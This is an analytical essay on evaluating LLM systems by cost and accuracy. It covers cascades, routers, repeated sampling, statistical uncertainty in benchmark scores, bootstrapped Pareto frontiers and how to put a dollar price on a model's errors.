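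Research on multi-agent systems, in which several model instances exchange messages, still often uses a single model call as the baseline. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine such studies and found 123 comparisons where the multi-agent system beat a single call and the original study also reported a baseline that sampled one model several times. In 53 of them, the multi-agent system did not beat the repeated-sampling baseline.

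One of the studies had five agents answer a question and then debate it. Averaged over 14 pairs of model and benchmark, a single call was 67.0% accurate, a majority vote on the agents' initial answers was 74.7% accurate, and the debate was 71.5% accurate. The debate therefore cost more than the vote and was less accurate.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes crediting a system with a gain only if the baseline used at least as many resources. A debate can use far more than it seems to, because each agent reads the others' messages. With K agents and T rounds, the debate uses as many tokens as

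KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

single calls, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one call. If prompts and answers are equally long, two rounds between five agents use as many tokens as 20 single calls.

Repeated calls can also beat a single agent that uses tools. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, gave both approaches up to $2 per problem on 216 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. At every budget, repeated independent calls solved more problems than SWE-agent, which could run and debug its code in a terminal. The agent still solved fewer problems when its budget was split into three separate runs.

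To compare a cheap attempt with an expensive one, Dong and Shigida calculate

−ln(1 − p) / c

where p is an attempt's chance of success and c its cost. The option with the highest value is the best one to repeat when the budget is large. Suppose a single call succeeds 20% of the time for $0.05, and an agent succeeds 60% of the time for $0.50. The values are 4.5 and 1.8. Ten calls cost as much as one agent run, and at least one of them succeeds 89% of the time.

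Here p must be the chance of success on the specific problem being retried. If a model always solves the same fifth of the problems and never solves the rest, its average is also 20%, but retrying gains nothing. The calculation also holds only if someone or something can recognise the right answer. Codeforces has an automatic judge that does this, but most users have no equivalent.

### The cost and accuracy of a cascade

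A cascade's results depend on its checker, which may be a set of tests, a confidence score or another model. Let the cheap model cost c₁ per query and be right with probability p, let the strong model cost c₂, and let each check cost k. The checker wrongly rejects a share α of the right answers and wrongly accepts a share β of the wrong ones. The share of queries that reach the strong model is then

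e = pα + (1 − p)(1 − β)

and the expected results per query are

cost = c₁ + k + e × c₂

accuracy = p(1 − α) + pα × s_R + (1 − p)(1 − β) × s_W

The strong model's accuracy is s_R on queries the cheap model gets right and s_W on the rest. The two accuracies need separate figures because queries the cheap model gets wrong tend to be hard for the strong model too.

Take 1,000 queries. The cheap model costs $10 in total and gets 700 right. The strong model costs $100 and gets 900 right, made up of 690 of those 700 and 210 of the other 300. Checking every answer costs $2. The last column shows what a random mixture of the two models would achieve for the same money:

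| Checker | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Queries escalated | Cost | Accuracy | Random mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 300 | $42 | 91.0% | 77.1% |
| Good | 10% | 10% | 340 | $46 | 88.8% | 78.0% |
| Lenient | 10% | 40% | 250 | $37 | 82.5% | 76.0% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 500 | $62 | 80.0% | 81.6% |

With a perfect checker, the cascade dominates the strong model because it keeps the cheap model's right answers to ten queries that the strong model would have got wrong. With the good checker, it comes within 1.2 points of the strong model at less than half the cost. With the lenient checker, its gain over the cheap model alone is about a third smaller than with the good checker. With the coin toss, the cascade is worse than random mixing, because each escalated query still incurs the cost of the cheap model and the check.

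An expensive checker can also remove the gain. If the good checker cost $0.06 per answer, the cascade would cost $104, and the strong model would dominate it.

*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives a quick test of whether a cheap first stage saves money. The stage's acceptance rate must exceed its cost divided by the second stage's cost, which here is $12 / $100, or 12%. All four cascades in the table pass easily, including the useless one, because the test does not account for accuracy. The test also applies only to two-stage cascades. If three models cost 1, 2 and 100 units, a first stage that accepts 10% of answers fails the test against the second, which requires more than 50%. But removing that first stage could raise the average cost from 12.8 to 22 units if the share of queries reaching the third model rose from 10% to 20%.

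### Checkers in practice

The lenient checker in the table is realistic. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, had a small Qwen2.5 model solve hard mathematics problems and asked other models to check its solutions without seeing the answer key. GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong solutions. The stronger GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5%, but it also rejected many correct solutions, so it would have escalated 46% of the queries when only 39% of the solutions were wrong.

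Improving the cheap model can make its mistakes harder to catch. On easier mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 12% of the wrong solutions from the smallest Qwen model and 55% of those from a Qwen model 28 times as large. Rajput and colleagues think this is because a better model's mistakes are more convincing. The better model also makes fewer mistakes, so the cascade may still improve.

An analyst can't use the checker's verdicts to measure a cascade's accuracy. In one experiment, Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained the cheap model on corrected answers. The verdicts implied an error rate of about 3% throughout, but the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%.

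A bad checker also limits what retries can achieve. If the cheap model in the example retried until the lenient checker accepted an answer, and every attempt had the same chances as the first, 84% of accepted answers (630 of every 750) would be right. That is below the strong model's 90%, and more retries would not raise it. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found such ceilings on HumanEval. Weaker models more often wrote wrong programs that passed the standard tests, and some could not have matched a single call to GPT-4o, even with unlimited retries. When a wrong program counted as a loss, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

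A report should also compare a cascade with its own cheap model. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) describes a cascade that checks whether documents support a claim. It escalates only 30% of claims to a frontier model, but it costs 61 times as much as the cheap model, Jev, alone. The cascade was 0.8 points more accurate than Jev, with a 95% interval from −3.4 to 4.9. It seemed to approve fewer unsupported claims (19% against 23%), though the evidence for that was borderline too. A buyer who worries mainly about false approvals might still pay for the cascade, but the accuracy results give little reason to.

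### What routers achieve

Routing is harder than checking an answer, because a router must predict from the query alone which model will succeed. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several routers on a pool of 13 leading models and plotted them on the same frontier as the single models. The most successful router, Avengers-Pro, which groups similar queries together, raised average accuracy by up to 4% relative to GPT-5, the best single model, or matched GPT-5 at 31.7% lower cost. Almost no single model or other router beat it on both cost and accuracy. These figures use each router's best setting, chosen after seeing the results, so a buyer who must choose beforehand may gain less.

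Other routers did worse than using GPT-5 for everything. The commercial router OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate, but it chose from its own pool of models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of its routing method.

In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average. One of these simply finds similar past queries and picks the model that did best on them. Even the best configurations were 10.6 to 29.4 points below an oracle, an imaginary router that picks a model with the right answer whenever there is one. With more training data and larger networks, eight of the routers improved by only 1.24 points on average. Lu and colleagues conclude that routers mostly learn which models are good in general, and seldom learn which one will get a particular query right.

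### The perfect-selection ceiling

In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) measured what perfect selection would achieve with 21 models on 16 benchmarks. They ran every model ten times on every question. For each question, their selector picked the model with the highest chance of success, as estimated from those same runs.

Compared with the most accurate single model on each benchmark, perfect selection reduced the error rate by 54% on average. It could also match that model's accuracy at 85% lower cost. The 54% is the average of each benchmark's percentage reduction, and nearly solved benchmarks raise it. On the Python version of HumanEval-X, accuracy rose from 97.4% to 99.5%, an 80% reduction in errors. On the much harder Terminal-Bench 2.0, it rose from 40.8% to 49.0%, a 14% reduction in errors. Average accuracy rose from 82.4% to 88.8%, so the average error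 rate fell by 36%.

Part of an oracle's apparent advantage can be luck. If 21 models each answered every question once, with a 50% chance of being right, at least one would nearly always be right, but choosing a model in advance would still give an expected accuracy of only 50%. Fowler and colleagues correct for this in the 54% figure, which makes it more credible than a count of questions that at least one model solved.

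The paper also reports an 82% reduction, which requires running all 21 models ten times on each question and having a perfect, free judge pick the best answer. The paper's summary says its comparisons are at matched cost, but these runs averaged $9.34 per question, compared with $0.17 for the best single model.

No buyer can use this selector, because it needs to know how the models do on a question before choosing one. Fowler and colleagues say that the frontier is "not a deployment strategy", but elsewhere they describe the gains as achievable today with existing models. Results from real routers do not support that. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) quotes averages from LLMRouterBench's pool of small models, where the best single model scored 68.0%, the best router 71.9% and the oracle 91.6%. The router achieved about a sixth of the possible gain. *The Capability Frontier* lists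 Martian as an affiliation for every author. Martian sells model routing and benefits if customers believe the possible gain is large. The paper's measurements are still a useful estimate of how much a better router could gain.

### Finding good combinations cheaply

Ten models can form 45 two-model cascades, and each may have several confidence thresholds. The analyst can run each model once on every task, record its answer, cost and checker verdict, and calculate the results of every cascade from those records. The analyst should choose the thresholds on one set of tasks and report results on another, because the best of several hundred combinations will rank first partly by luck.

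This shortcut fails when one model's output becomes another's input, as in a workflow with a planner and a solver. Xie and colleagues designed the search method described earlier for such workflows. At 10% of the cost of testing every option, it found 98% of the frontier on a data-transformation benchmark but only 58% on HotpotQA. Tripling the spending on HotpotQA raised coverage to 74%. The missing options may matter little, however. In a check on new queries from two benchmarks, the recommended options missed a third of the frontier points but kept nearly all of the area under the frontier. The method assumes a fixed workflow, and Xie and colleagues leave workflows with retries to future research.

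A buyer who needs only one good agent can use successive halving, a simpler method that tests every candidate on a few tasks, drops the weaker ones and spends the remaining budget on the rest. Srinivasan (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, replayed records from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and found that it reached its selection target on SWE-bench for 6.6% of the cost of full testing. It was the cheapest method on six of seven benchmarks and tied for cheapest on the seventh. The calculation assumed that the buyer knew the cost of each task in advance, so real savings could be smaller.

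### Which combinations belong on the frontier

An analyst should plot a retry strategy, cascade or router as an ordinary option if a buyer could run it on a new query without the answer key. Its cost should cover every call, including checks and rejected attempts. It can then dominate single models or be dominated by them.

The analyst should show results that need perfect selection as a separate line, with a label such as "ceiling (requires knowing the right answer)", and leave them out when calculating the frontier. Including them would remove real options from the frontier and replace them with ones nobody can buy.

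Whether a buyer can use a retry strategy depends on how well they can check the results. A company with thorough tests of its own can retry until a program passes. For a company without tests, a score based on the benchmark's hidden tests is only an upper bound, and the chart should show what retrying achieves with a checker the company actually has.

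## How sure one can be that a model is on the frontier

A configuration's cost and score are measured on a limited number of tasks and runs, so its place on the frontier is an estimate. In Moon's study of 30 contest problems, Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort is off the frontier because GPT-5.6 Terra was cheaper and solved 28 problems, while Sonnet averaged 27.8. Another set of 30 problems could easily have put Sonnet ahead on score.

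### Where the noise comes from

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of noise in a score. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, since another equally good set might have been easier or harder for the model. Prediction noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. If a model runs k times on each of n tasks, the variance of its average score is

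variance = D / n + P / (n × k)

where D is how much the model's chance of success varies between tasks and P is how much its results vary between runs of the same task. Extra runs reduce only the second term.

Suppose a model solves 80% of tasks on average, with D = 0.06 and P = 0.10. On 30 tasks run once each, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is 7.3 percentage points. Running each task five times lowers it to 5.2 points, and more runs of the same tasks cannot lower it below 4.5. Running 150 different tasks once each takes the same number of runs as running 30 tasks five times, but lowers the standard error to 3.3 points.

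Prediction noise can be large for agents. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models and two scaffolds. The score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Even with the temperature at zero, the standard deviation was more than 1.5 points. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compares six pairings of a coding agent and a model. Their average scores spanned 0.0095 on the study's quality measure, less than the standard deviation of 0.0107 across a typical pairing's own runs, so ranking the six on one run each would be close to random.

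A coding agent's cost also varies between runs. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) puts the typical spread at a factor of 1.34, so an agent that usually costs $1 per run will often cost anywhere from $0.75 to $1.34. The spread in dollars grew almost in proportion to the average cost, so dollar figures are least certain at the expensive end of a chart.

A few very expensive runs can matter more than this ordinary variation. In Moon's study, a single call raised Claude Fable 5's average cost from 15.5 to 21.6 cents per call. A test can also miss such runs and underestimate the cost, which is harder to notice. If a model is very expensive on one problem in 50, a test of 30 problems has a 55% chance of including none of those problems. Moon decided in advance not to report the 99th percentile of cost for any test with fewer than 100 problems.

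### Intervals for the four configurations

A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. Moon gives one for each cost and each accuracy, and warns that with 30 problems the 95% is only approximate:

| Configuration | Mean cost per call | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no effort setting | $0.017 to $0.030 | 78% to 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no effort setting | $0.044 to $0.101 | 81% to 99% |
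| Claude Sonnet 5, high | $0.051 to $0.116 | 83% to 100% |
| Claude Fable 5, no effort setting | $0.112 to $0.367 | 88% to 100% |

Terra's cost interval is entirely below the others, so Terra is clearly the cheapest of the four. That is enough to put it on the Pareto frontier, even though these results can't show whether it is more accurate than Sonnet 5.

The other three need higher accuracy than Terra to be on the frontier, and the results don't clearly establish that for any of them. Fable 5 has a perfect score, but it solved only two more problems than Terra. If the two models were equally accurate and their results differed on two problems, both differences would favour Fable 5 one time in four. A buyer can be confident that Fable 5 costs several times as much as Terra, but much less confident that it solves more problems of this kind.

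### Why five runs of 30 problems are not 150 problems

Sonnet 5 with no effort setting gave 137 correct answers in 150 calls. Treating these as 150 independent results gives an accuracy interval of 87% to 96%. Moon's interval is nearly twice as wide because Moon treats the 30 problems as the independent units and keeps the five calls on each problem together.

The wider interval is the right one. On problem 11, all five calls gave the same wrong answer at the same cost of $0.000648. Those five failures are evidence about one problem, and a sixth call would probably have added little. Repeated calls help measure how reliably a model solves a given problem, but not how it would do on problems outside the test.

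The same error occurs whenever tasks come in groups, such as ten questions about one document. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, reports that standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones when they account for repeated sampling. By contrast, AI Snake Oil calculated the error bars in its charts of coding agents, for both cost and accuracy, from five complete runs of HumanEval. Those bars show how much results might differ in another run, but not how much they might differ on other problems.

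### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

If two models' separate 95% intervals don't overlap, that is good evidence that the models differ, but overlapping intervals don't show that they are equal. When two models are tested on the same tasks, a hard set of tasks lowers both scores, and this shared variation cancels out in the difference between them. Separate intervals include that variation twice, so they can overlap even when the models differ.

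A paired comparison avoids this by calculating the difference dᵢ between the two models on each task. The standard error of the average difference, d̄, is

SE = √( ((d₁ − d̄)² + … + (dₙ − d̄)²) / (n(n − 1)) )

Suppose model A solves 82 of 100 tasks and model B solves 74. Their separate intervals, 74% to 90% and 65% to 83%, overlap a lot. But suppose both models solved the same 72 tasks, A alone solved another ten, and B alone solved another two. The paired interval for A's lead is then 1.4 to 14.6 points. Ignoring the pairing would widen it to −3.4 to 19.4 points.

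In Moon's results, the cost intervals for the two Sonnet 5 configurations overlap almost completely, but the paired interval for the one-cent difference described earlier excludes zero. For accuracy, the paired interval runs from −2.7 to +4.7 points. This is much narrower than one would expect from the separate intervals, but it includes zero, so it is still unclear which configuration is more accurate.

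Wang calculates how far apart two models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 problems must score for the difference to be statistically significant. With one run each and separate standard errors, the threshold is 11 points. Pairing the results by problem lowers it to 8, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps this much because prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in a paired comparison.

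*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing the score difference between each pair of models, with its standard error, alongside the scores. Ten equally good models form 45 pairs, and about two of those pairs would seem to differ at the 5% significance level by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a single test of all the models, which is equivalent to the paired comparison when there are only two.

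### Bootstrapping the frontier

Whether a model is on the frontier depends on its cost, its score and every competitor's results, so no simple formula gives the uncertainty. The bootstrap, a method that simulates new samples by redrawing from the old one, handles all of these together:

1. Draw tasks at random from the test until there are as many as in the original. Put each task back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
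2. For each drawn task, take every configuration's runs on it, with both their scores and their costs.
3. Recalculate each configuration's average cost and score.
4. Find the frontier again by the original rule, whether staircase or hull.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times and report how often each configuration was on the frontier.

Step 2 preserves the pairing, because a hard task that appears twice counts twice for every model. It also preserves the link between cost and success, which matters if a model's failures are its most expensive runs.

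*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) adds a second stage that also redraws the 16 runs within each selected question. This is reasonable with 16 runs, but with two or three runs it would count part of the run-to-run noise twice, because that noise already affects each question's average.

Fable 5 would be on the frontier in 83% to 87% of redraws. It solved all 30 problems, so it scores 100% in every redraw and leaves the frontier only if a cheaper configuration also scores 100%. Terra does so when a redraw includes neither of the two problems it failed, which has a probability of (28/30)³⁰, or about 13%. One Sonnet 5 configuration failed at least once on at least three problems and the other on at least five, so together they add at most about 5 percentage points to the chance that Fable 5 leaves the frontier.

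This makes Fable 5's place on the frontier look safer than it is, because Fable 5 never failed and the bootstrap can only reuse observed results. The share of redraws measures how stable the frontier is when the mix of tasks changes, not the probability that a model is truly on it. In a test this small, the analyst should also give the raw counts.

Individual models often stay on the frontier even when the full set of models on it changes. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) compares methods for shortening a model's reasoning. On HarmBench, a safety benchmark, the same frontier came back in 30.8% of 10,000 redraws, although its two members were on it in 91.2% and 99.8%. Other methods close to the frontier sometimes joined them. On FaithEval, the same frontier came back in 95.3% of redraws. Reporting how often each model is on the frontier is therefore more useful than giving one figure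 for the whole set.

The number of comparisons in which a method is on the frontier can also change when the test items are redrawn. In *STARE* (2026), a study of agents that analyse long videos, one method was on the frontier in 11 of 18 comparisons, but in only about nine on average when the videos were redrawn. By contrast, *ROM* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method for stopping reasoning early stayed on the frontier in 94% to 100% of redraws in each of 25 settings. The method shortened responses by 28% to 77%, so its place did not depend only on small differences in accuracy.

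*Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) presents a method with a formal guarantee for tests in which people choose the better of two answers, judging one quality at a time, such as code or mathematics. The method tests in rounds, stops testing a model once it is clear whether that model is on the frontier, and spends the remaining comparisons on doubtful cases. With the accepted risk of error set at 5%, it identifies the whole frontier correctly at least 95% of the time, provided that the statistical model of people's choices holds. Halving the gap between models roughly quadruples the comparisons needed, and with an exact tie the test might never end. Partly for this reason, Shan and colleagues exclude a model only if another beats it on every quality.

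Their frontiers have no cost axis. The search method of Xie and colleagues, described earlier, allows for uncertainty in cost, but they acknowledge that it has no such guarantee.

### The bias from picking winners

The highest score in a comparison is usually too high, because a model is more likely to come first when it has been lucky. Suppose ten configurations all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each score has a standard error of 4 points, as it would on 100 tasks. With independent errors, the highest of the ten scores will be about 86% on average:

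80 + 1.54 × 4 ≈ 86.2

where 1.54 is the expected maximum of ten draws from a standard normal distribution. Sharing the same tasks reduces the bias. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the expected best score is about 84.4%.

The bias also adds false members to the frontier. If these ten configurations have different costs, only the cheapest is truly on the frontier, because the rest cost more for the same accuracy. But the algorithm keeps every configuration that scores higher than all the cheaper ones. If there are no tied scores, it will keep an average of

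1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.9

configurations. The chart would then show accuracy rising with price when extra spending buys nothing.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this bias, known as the winner's curse, on 14 benchmarks. Adjusting for it lowers the scores of the two leaders on SWE-bench Verified, which were tied at 79.2%, to 78.3%. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point adjustment. On LiveBench's instruction-following test, which has only 50 tasks, the leader's adjustment was 3.9 points.

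Their correction redraws about 270 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks at a time. In each redraw, it finds the new winner and measures how far that entry's score exceeds its score on all 500 tasks. The estimated bias is the average excess multiplied by √(270/500), which adjusts for the full test being less noisy. Redrawing all 500 tasks would amount to treating the small gaps between the leaders as real, even though they may be mostly luck. In smaller redraws, the noise is large compared with those gaps, so nearly tied entries have nearly equal chances of winning.

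To test the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked the entries on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. It accounts only for the luck of which tasks are in the test, and it can overcorrect when the true differences are about as large as the noise. The correction is for rankings by score, so using it on a frontier would require further work.

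### Held-out tasks and fresh runs

The simplest remedy is to choose the frontier on one set of tasks and report its costs and scores on another. The second set played no part in the choice, so good luck on the first set does not carry over. But splitting 100 tasks in half leaves only 50 for choosing, which makes it more likely that one selects the wrong configurations.

Fresh runs on the same tasks remove the luck of individual runs, but a model that did well because the test had many tasks suited to it will do well again. Fresh runs are most useful when the buyer cares about exactly those tasks or when prediction noise is much larger than data noise.

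Selection bias is particularly large when the analyst picks a winner for every question, as Fowler and colleagues do in calculating what a perfect selector could achieve. For L equally good models that each run G times, they approximate the bias as

bias ≈ σ √(2 ln L / G)

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. Adding models increases the bias, and quadrupling the number of runs halves it.

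Their correction uses this pattern. They calculate the perfect selector's result with different numbers of runs and fit a curve of the form

result(G) = α + βG^(−λ)

The second term approaches zero as G grows, so α estimates the result with unlimited runs. In simulations, this curve fitted well only with about 50 runs or more. The study had ten, so it used a more flexible curve and checked that curve against a statistical model of question difficulty, topics and each model's strengths.

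The correction lowered average accuracy only from 89.4% to 88.8%, but it raised the average cost from 5.4 to 8.3 cents per question. Nearly all of that increase came from Terminal-Bench. A budget based on the uncorrected figure would have been about a third too low. Extrapolating from ten runs is risky. An analyst comparing ten or twenty ordinary configurations would do better to use held-out tasks.

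### Attainment curves

A search with random steps can find different good configurations, at different costs, each time it is repeated, so the whole frontier can change between repetitions. Averaging these frontiers point by point makes no sense, because the points on one don't correspond to the points on another. An attainment curve instead records, for each cost, the best accuracy that each repetition reached at or below that cost. The analyst then plots the median across repetitions at each cost, with a measure of the spread.

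*Agentic AutoRAG* (Strand, Jakob and colleagues, 2026) used such curves to compare methods for configuring a system that answers questions from a collection of healthcare documents. The paper's own method uses a language model to choose which configuration to try next. Each method ran ten times, with a different random seed and 30 trials each time. The chart shows the median accuracy at each cost and a band containing the middle half of the ten results.

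The median curve for Strand and colleagues' method reached 77% accuracy at $0.00074 per query. The strongest alternative, a standard statistical search that started with results from 30 earlier trials, reached 71.5% at $0.00128. The alternative was ahead only at costs between about $0.0001 and $0.00024, where neither curve reached 60%. A few lucky searches did not explain the gap, since all ten searches with their method reached 71.5%, compared with five of ten for the alternative.

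The bands show how much results vary between searches, but they omit an important source of noise, the choice of questions, because every search used the same 100. The winning configurations were also scored on the same questions that guided the search, which probably makes their scores somewhat too high. In a separate experiment on accuracy alone, Strand and colleagues avoided this bias by retesting the winners on 300 new questions.

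The same kind of chart works for an ordinary comparison of models. Each bootstrap redraw produces a staircase, and the analyst can plot the median accuracy at each cost with a band containing the middle 95% of the redraws. This band does reflect chance variation in which questions the test included. If the band is wide at a buyer's budget, the test had too few tasks to determine what accuracy that budget can buy.

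## Choosing one model from the frontier

A Pareto frontier removes the options that nobody should choose, but it doesn't rank the ones that remain. In Moon's results, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Fable 5 are both on the frontier, and Fable 5 costs nine times as much per problem. To choose between them, a buyer has to decide how much a wrong answer matters.

### More dimensions, fewer eliminations

Adding speed or reliability as a further dimension usually makes the choice harder, because an option can now stay on the frontier by being good at one more thing. Suppose that n options have scores on d dimensions, that the scores on each dimension are independent of the scores on the others, and that there are no ties. The expected number of undominated options, U(n, d), is then

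U(n, 1) = 1

U(n, d) = U(1, d − 1)/1 + U(2, d − 1)/2 + … + U(n, d − 1)/n

To see why, sort the options from best to worst on one dimension. Only the options above the kth one can dominate it, so it survives if none of them beats it on all the remaining dimensions. Among the first k options, U(k, d − 1) are undominated on those dimensions on average, and each of the k is equally likely to be one of them. The kth option therefore survives with probability U(k, d − 1)/k. With 20 options, the formula gives:

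| Dimensions | Undominated options (of 20) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 |
| 5 | 14.2 |

In practice, the dimensions are seldom independent. If more accurate models tend to cost more, more models stay on the frontier than the formula predicts. Adding speed changes the frontier little if cheaper models also tend to be faster. Barring exact ties, though, adding a dimension never removes a model from the frontier.

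### A price for each error

Michael Zellinger and Matt Thomson of the California Institute of Technology propose a way to rank the survivors in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*. They convert everything the buyer cares about into dollars. The reward from a single query is

reward = −(C + λ_L × L + λ_E × E + λ_A × A)

C is the dollar cost of the query and L is the response time. E is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 otherwise, and A is 1 if the system declines to answer. The user would pay λ_L to save one second, λ_E to avoid one wrong answer (the price of error) and λ_A to avoid one refusal. The best configuration has the highest average reward, which means the lowest total cost once mistakes and delays are included. Buyers can add terms for other concerns, such as privacy.

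The prices depend on the job. For a hospital that uses a model to take medical notes, Zellinger and Thomson suggest a price of error above $100 and a latency price of perhaps $1 per minute. For a shop's search engine, an error might cost $1, but an extra tenth of a second could drive customers away.

When all prices are positive, the option with the highest reward is always on the Pareto frontier. If another option dominated it, that option would be at least as good on every term and better on at least one, so its reward would be higher. Zellinger and Thomson also prove the converse, that every point on the frontier has the highest reward under some set of prices, but only under "regularity conditions". These conditions can fail when a buyer chooses from a short list of separate models.

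They also prove a result for comparing two adjustable systems, such as two cascades with different confidence thresholds. If the first earns at least as much as the second at every set of prices, no frontier setting of the second dominates one of the first. (The theorem as printed has the two systems the wrong way round, but the proof establishes this version.)

### The break-even between Terra and Fable 5

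Suppose that a buyer doesn't care about speed and that the models always answer. Terra costs $0.0232 per problem and got 6.67% of Moon's problems wrong. Fable 5 costs $0.2158 and got none wrong. The total costs are equal when the price of error is

λ_E = (0.2158 − 0.0232) / 0.0667 ≈ $2.89

Terra is the better choice if an error costs less than $2.89, and Fable 5 is better if it costs more. An error that takes an employee ten minutes to fix at $30 an hour costs $5, so Fable 5 is worth its price in that case. Terra dominates both versions of Claude Sonnet 5, so neither is the best choice, whatever an error costs.

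Charging for time raises the break-even. Fable 5's median response took ten seconds longer than Terra's. At $1 per minute, that costs about $0.17, and the break-even becomes $5.39. The true break-even is probably higher, because the formula should use average times rather than medians. One eight-minute response from Fable 5 adds 24 seconds to the average of the 20 timed responses.

The option invented earlier to lie below the convex hull costs $0.15 per problem and is 95% accurate. No price of error makes it the best choice:

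| Price of error | Terra | Invented option | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.09 | $0.20 | $0.22 |
| $2.89 | $0.22 | $0.29 | $0.22 |
| $5 | $0.36 | $0.40 | $0.22 |
| $10 | $0.69 | $0.65 | $0.22 |

The invented option beats Terra only when an error costs more than $7.61 and beats Fable 5 only when an error costs less than $1.32, so it never beats both at the same error cost.

The result changes if the buyer can't spend more than $0.15 on any query, because that limit rules out Fable 5 but not Terra. If the invented option costs $0.15 on every query, it is then the best choice whenever an error costs more than $7.61.

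### What 30 problems can settle

The $2.89 break-even depends on a difference of only two problems. Moon's 95% intervals for accuracy are 77.9% to 99.2% for Terra and 88.4% to 100% for Fable 5. At the ends most favourable to Fable 5, the gap is 22.1 points and the break-even falls to $0.87. At the opposite ends, Terra is both cheaper and more accurate, so Fable 5 isn't worth buying however much an error costs. The break-even therefore has almost no upper limit that these data can establish.

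Uncertainty about cost matters much less. With the observed accuracies and the ends of the cost intervals, the range is $1.22 to $5.24.

Combining the ends of separate intervals exaggerates the uncertainty, but a paired comparison of the two models couldn't rule out equal accuracy either. With the same pattern of results on 600 problems, the accuracy gap would be known to within about 2 points, and the break-even would fall between roughly $2.20 and $4.10. The AIME contest that Moon used has only 30 problems a year.

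Even so, the results are enough for some buyers to choose a model. With cost and accuracy both at the ends of their ranges most favourable to Fable 5, the break-even is still $0.37 per mistake avoided. Someone who would pay only 10 cents to avoid a mistake can therefore choose Terra with confidence.

A buyer with a high price of error has to choose without such confidence, but the possible losses are very unequal. Suppose an error costs $100. If the two models are equally accurate, choosing Fable 5 wastes 19 cents per query. If Fable 5 is 6.7 points more accurate, choosing Terra costs an extra $6.47 per query. Fable 5 is the better choice, since nothing in the results suggests that it is less accurate than Terra.

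Buyers are also often unsure how much a mistake costs them. Zellinger and Thomson recommend listing the best model at a range of prices per mistake, because the same model is often best over a wide range. If mistakes vary in severity and the buyer must pick one model for all queries, only the average cost of a mistake matters. If 90% of mistakes cost $0.50 and 10% cost $50, the average is $5.45, so Fable 5 would be the better choice. This assumes that serious mistakes make up the same share of both models' mistakes. If they don't, the buyer needs a separate price for each kind of mistake.

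### A price for a wrong diagnosis

To show how a business could estimate its price of error, Zellinger and Thomson work through medical diagnosis. They multiply the cost of a malpractice lawsuit by the chance that a diagnostic error leads to one:

price of error = cost of a lawsuit × P(error | lawsuit) × P(lawsuit) / P(error)

They put the cost of a lawsuit at $500,000, based on a reported average payout of $485,348. Two-thirds of lawsuits involve a genuine error. A doctor faces a claim about once in 13.5 years, which they take to be once in 100,000 diagnoses. They assume that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. The result is

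$500,000 × (2/3) × (1/100,000) / (1/100) ≈ $333

However, they first give the estimate as about $1,000 and later as a range of $100 to $1,000, while their calculation gives $333. It would give $1,000 if one diagnosis in 300 were wrong, and $67 if one in 20 were. The error rate is the weakest input, because they adapted it from a study that counted how many adults experience a diagnostic error each year.

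The choice between Terra and Fable 5 is the same whether the error cost is $333 or $1,000, since both are far above $2.89. But the difference matters for Zellinger and Thomson's suggestion that medical diagnosis may be better off with a single large model than with a cascade. By their results, when time costs $10 per minute, the single model wins only if an error costs more than $1,000, so the cascade would win at $333. When time costs $0.50 per minute, the single model wins at either figure.

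The estimate also covers only legal costs, so it counts an error as $0 if the harmed patient never sues. So $333 is at best the price of error for whoever pays the damages, and the price for the patient would be much higher.

### Reasoning models and cascades in 2025

In June 2025, Zellinger and Thomson applied their method to three models that reason before answering (o3, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 235B) and three that don't (GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B). On 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems, the reasoning models made far fewer mistakes but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to 10 times as long.

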